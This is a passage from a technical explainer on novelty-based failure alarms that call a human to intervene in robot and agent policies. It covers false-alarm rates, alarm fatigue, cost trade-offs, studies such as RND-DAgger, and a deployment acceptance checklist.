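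Staged failures can reveal such a fault, but additional familiar runs won't. If the alarm catches all of 20 staged failures, the designer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14% of failures of that kind. Lowering that bound to 5% requires catching all of 59 staged failures.

### How many of the calls are false

An alarm that catches most failures can still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose 5% of 1,000 episodes would end in failure, giving 50 failures and 950 successes. The table applies the rates that Römer and colleagues measured for FIPER's combined alarm.

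| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes spared | Useful calls | False calls | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 29.5 | 123.5 | 20.5 |
| Band | 72% | 84% | 36 | 152 | 14 |
| Per step | 91% | 65% | 45.5 | 332.5 | 4.5 |

With the per-step threshold, a human would answer about 46 useful calls and 333 false ones, so 88% of the calls would be false. With the band, there would be 36 useful calls and 152 false ones, so 81% would be false. Successes outnumber failures 19 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false calls than useful ones.

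These rates come from tests in which about seven in ten runs had deliberately altered objects. Successful runs in everyday use would mostly be familiar, so the false alarm rate should be lower, but it would have to be much lower for most calls to be useful. Even if the alarm sounded in only 5% of successful runs and still caught 91% of failures, 1,000 runs with 50 failures would produce 47.5 false calls and 45.5 useful ones.

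### How people respond to false alarms

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies that put the share of hospital alarms that are false or clinically insignificant at 80% to 99%, a range that includes both figures above. Staff react to frequent false alarms by responding more slowly, or by silencing, disabling or ignoring the devices. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described silencing a repeated alarm without checking the patient. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden drop in blood pressure because the alarm was off. The patient survived but did not recover as well as hoped.

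*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reports a mean fatigue score of 27.6 among nurses for whom fewer than 30% of alarms were non-actionable, and 35.4 among those for whom more than 70% were. The study is cross-sectional, so it cannot establish that the alarms caused the fatigue.

Designers often choose sensitive thresholds. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, which aims to miss as few critical events as possible. It calls the result the cry-wolf phenomenon, in which operators trust the alarm less and respond to it later and less often. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same preference for sensitivity in systems that look for underwater mines.

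The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. In another simulator study it cites, false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. The size of the cry-wolf effect therefore has to be measured with the people who will answer the alarm.

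The per-step threshold catches 45.5 failures and the band catches 36, or 79% as many. The per-step threshold therefore no longer prevents more failures than the band if its extra false calls make operators only about a fifth less likely to act on an alarm.

### Comparing the price of a miss with the price of a call

Let $R$ be the cost of a missed failure divided by the cost of a call. Measured in calls, the total cost is

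$$\text{cost} = R \times \text{missed failures} + \text{number of calls}.$$

The table applies this to the same 1,000 episodes, and assumes for now that every useful call prevents the failure.

| Option | $R = 10$ | $R = 50$ | $R = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Constant | 358 | 1,178 | 4,253 |
| Band | 328 | 888 | 2,988 |
| Per step | 423 | 603 | 1,278 |
| Human attends every episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

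Switching from the band to the per-step threshold catches 9.5 more failures and adds 190 calls, so it is worthwhile if catching a failure is worth more than 20 calls. By the same calculation, having no alarm is best if catching a failure is worth less than about 5 calls, and having a human attend every episode is best if it is worth more than about 138. The constant threshold is best only in a very narrow range just above 5.

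If the human prevents only 80% of the failures they are called for, the switching point between the band and the per-step threshold rises from 20 to 25. Interventions do sometimes fail. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator who took over a bolting robot by remote control completed the task in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the robot collided with itself without the operator noticing. Taking manual control took 3 to 10 seconds, but a call also requires time for the work itself and interrupts whatever the operator was doing.

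In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for every step that the expert controls. The penalty is $\alpha \bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward per step that the expert earns and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.04 points per expert step. They test each method at several values of $\alpha$ because users will disagree about how large the penalty should be, and they acknowledge that in practice it would also change with time and context.

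When the costs are hard to estimate, a designer can base the threshold on the workload or on human judgement. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots' actions, describes both approaches. ThriftyDAgger requests help in unfamiliar or risky states, subject to a budget for human interventions, which controls the workload but not the number of misses. HG-DAgger lets a driver take over whenever they see fit, and sets a threshold on the policy's uncertainty from the states in which they did. Those states provide some information about danger, which conformal calibration on successful runs lacks.

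### Studies in which a novelty score calls an expert

Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, use RND to decide when an agent in training needs an expert. Their method, RND-DAgger, works in rounds:

1. The agent acts until the RND score exceeds the threshold, and the expert then takes control.
2. The expert keeps control until the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, between 5 and 30 depending on the task.
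3. The expert's actions join the training data, and the policy and the predictor both train again.
4. The threshold becomes twice the predictor's mean score on the enlarged training set.

The factor of two gave the best final performance among the values from 1 to 4 in all three test environments, but it sets no limit on false alarms. The table compares RND-DAgger with two methods that call the expert when the agent's action differs too much from the expert's. One of them, Ensemble-DAgger, also calls the expert when several copies of the policy disagree. All figures are averages over eight runs.

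| Method | Race car: laps completed | Takeovers | Maze: goals reached | Takeovers | Simulated runner: return | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without calls | 88% | – | 37% | – | 2,455 | – |
| Lazy-DAgger | 94% | 3,437 | 58% | 1,238 | 2,314 | 312 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 95% | 2,785 | 63% | 2,871 | 2,489 | 1,452 |
| RND-DAgger | 94% | 368 | 72% | 1,214 | 2,490 | 708 |

RND-DAgger performed similarly to or better than Ensemble-DAgger with far fewer takeovers. It also took less of the expert's time, 28 minutes rather than 52 for the race car and 27 rather than 86 for the maze. It needed fewer takeovers than Lazy-DAgger only on the race car.

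Some of the saving comes from step 2, which any method could adopt. An alarm that hands control back as soon as the score drops will probably call the human again shortly afterwards. Without step 2, takeovers for the runner rose from 708 to 1,985 while the return hardly changed. When Biré and colleagues added the same rule to Ensemble-DAgger, its expert time for the race car fell to 30 minutes, close to RND-DAgger's. In the maze its success rose to 71%, but it still needed 80 minutes of expert time.

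The experts in the table were computer programs. In a separate race car trial with a human expert, RND-DAgger matched a method in which the expert watches the whole time. It used a similar number of demonstrations and took less of the expert's time.

These results measure how well the agent performs after training, so they don't show how many accidents the calls prevented. The input at each step was a list of 18 to 137 numbers, and Biré and colleagues expect distracting random variation to cause trouble with image inputs. They also warn that the expert has to take control immediately, which may be impossible or dangerous in a fast-moving situation.

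Danesh and colleagues studied deployment more directly, and their results are less favourable to novelty scores. They took agents that had mastered their training tasks and tested them on altered versions of those tasks in 19 game, navigation and simulated robot environments. The agent could hand control to an expert program and take it back. The novelty detector was Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and flags inputs that land far from the sphere's centre. They did not test RND.

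No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Simple scores from the agent's own output, such as its highest action probability, significantly beat the novelty detector in 10 of them. Calling the expert at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, so random calls are a useful baseline for any alarm. In the example of 1,000 episodes, 378 random calls would reach about 19 of the 50 failures, while the same number of calls from FIPER's per-step threshold would reach 45.5.

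In the same study, Danesh and colleagues chose a threshold without using real failures. They trained a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks, used the original agent as the expert, and picked the threshold that earned the most reward on the training tasks. Choosing the threshold with access to the real test conditions improved results only slightly in most environments. A learned calling rule with the same access did much better in 10 of the 19 environments, so relying on a threshold on a single score was a bigger limitation than lacking access to the test conditions.

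Such learned rules also did better with raw observations than with the agent's features alone in 15 environments, while RND did better with features in the robot tests of Römer and colleagues. These findings are compatible because rewards taught the learned rules which details of the observation mattered, whereas RND has no such information and treats any unfamiliar detail as novel.

### What happens after the human answers

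Suppose a shadow on the floor sets off the alarm and the human finds nothing wrong. As with the new wallpaper, adding images of the shadow to the predictor's training data stops further calls about it. But a puddle may have features close to those of the shadow. With a random Fourier target of bandwidth 1, the earlier formula for one training point gives a minimum score of

$$1 - e^{-d^2}$$

at a distance $d$ from the new training input. If the puddle's features are 2 away from the shadow's, the minimum is 0.98, but at a distance of 0.3 it is only 0.09. If the encoder gives both the same features, the puddle gets exactly the shadow's low score. The overgeneralization that Jeong and colleagues describe can lower the scores of more distant inputs too.

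The designer should therefore keep a set of images of known dangers out of the predictor's training data and score them again after every update. If the puddle's score drops below the threshold, one option is to remove the shadow from the training data and accept the false alarms.

Every update also changes the scale of the scores, so an old threshold may no longer fit. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, use RND to control how much a robot policy explores, and note that the same features get different scores over time because the predictor keeps training. They count a score as novel if it is more than 1.28 standard deviations above a running average. This adjusts to the changing scale, but with roughly Gaussian scores it would flag about one input in ten even when nothing is unfamiliar. For an alarm, recalibrating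 the threshold on fresh successful runs is safer.

The human's corrections can also train the policy itself. *ARMADA* (2025) presents a system that detects a robot's failures and shares control with a human. After two rounds of training on the collected data, the rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier system in which a person decides when to step in. ARMADA started from a higher rate, so it had more room to improve. Fewer calls are an improvement only if failures also fall or stay low, because an alarm that has become worse at detecting danger would also call less often.

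### An acceptance checklist

1. For each danger the system cannot handle, run the paired feature-distance test for collapse on scenes with and without it. If a danger fails the test, the alarm needs another signal for it.
2. Check that the dangers that pass this test also get novelty scores above the threshold, including dangers that lie between familiar situations.
3. Change the lighting, background and clutter in tasks that the system still completes, and count the calls for each kind of change. Report these separately from the false alarms on familiar runs.
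4. Calibrate on successful runs that the predictor has not seen. Record $\delta$, the number of runs and the threshold type, and check that there are enough runs to support the chosen $\delta$.
5. Stage failures, including some in which the policy is confident and wrong, and report how many the alarm misses. Compare the result with random calls at the same rate and with a score from the policy's own output.
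6. Estimate the number of calls per day and the share that will be false at the expected failure rate. Agree on the price of a miss relative to a call before choosing the threshold.
7. Time the handover with the people who will do it, and compare it with the warning the alarm gives. Decide what the system does while it waits, and check that the score falls once the person has fixed the problem.
8. After deployment, log every call, its outcome and the response time. Review a random sample of episodes in which the alarm stayed silent, because misses generate no calls and will not appear in the log.
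9. Repeat steps 1 to 5 whenever the encoder, the policy or the predictor changes, using the same stored dangers each time.
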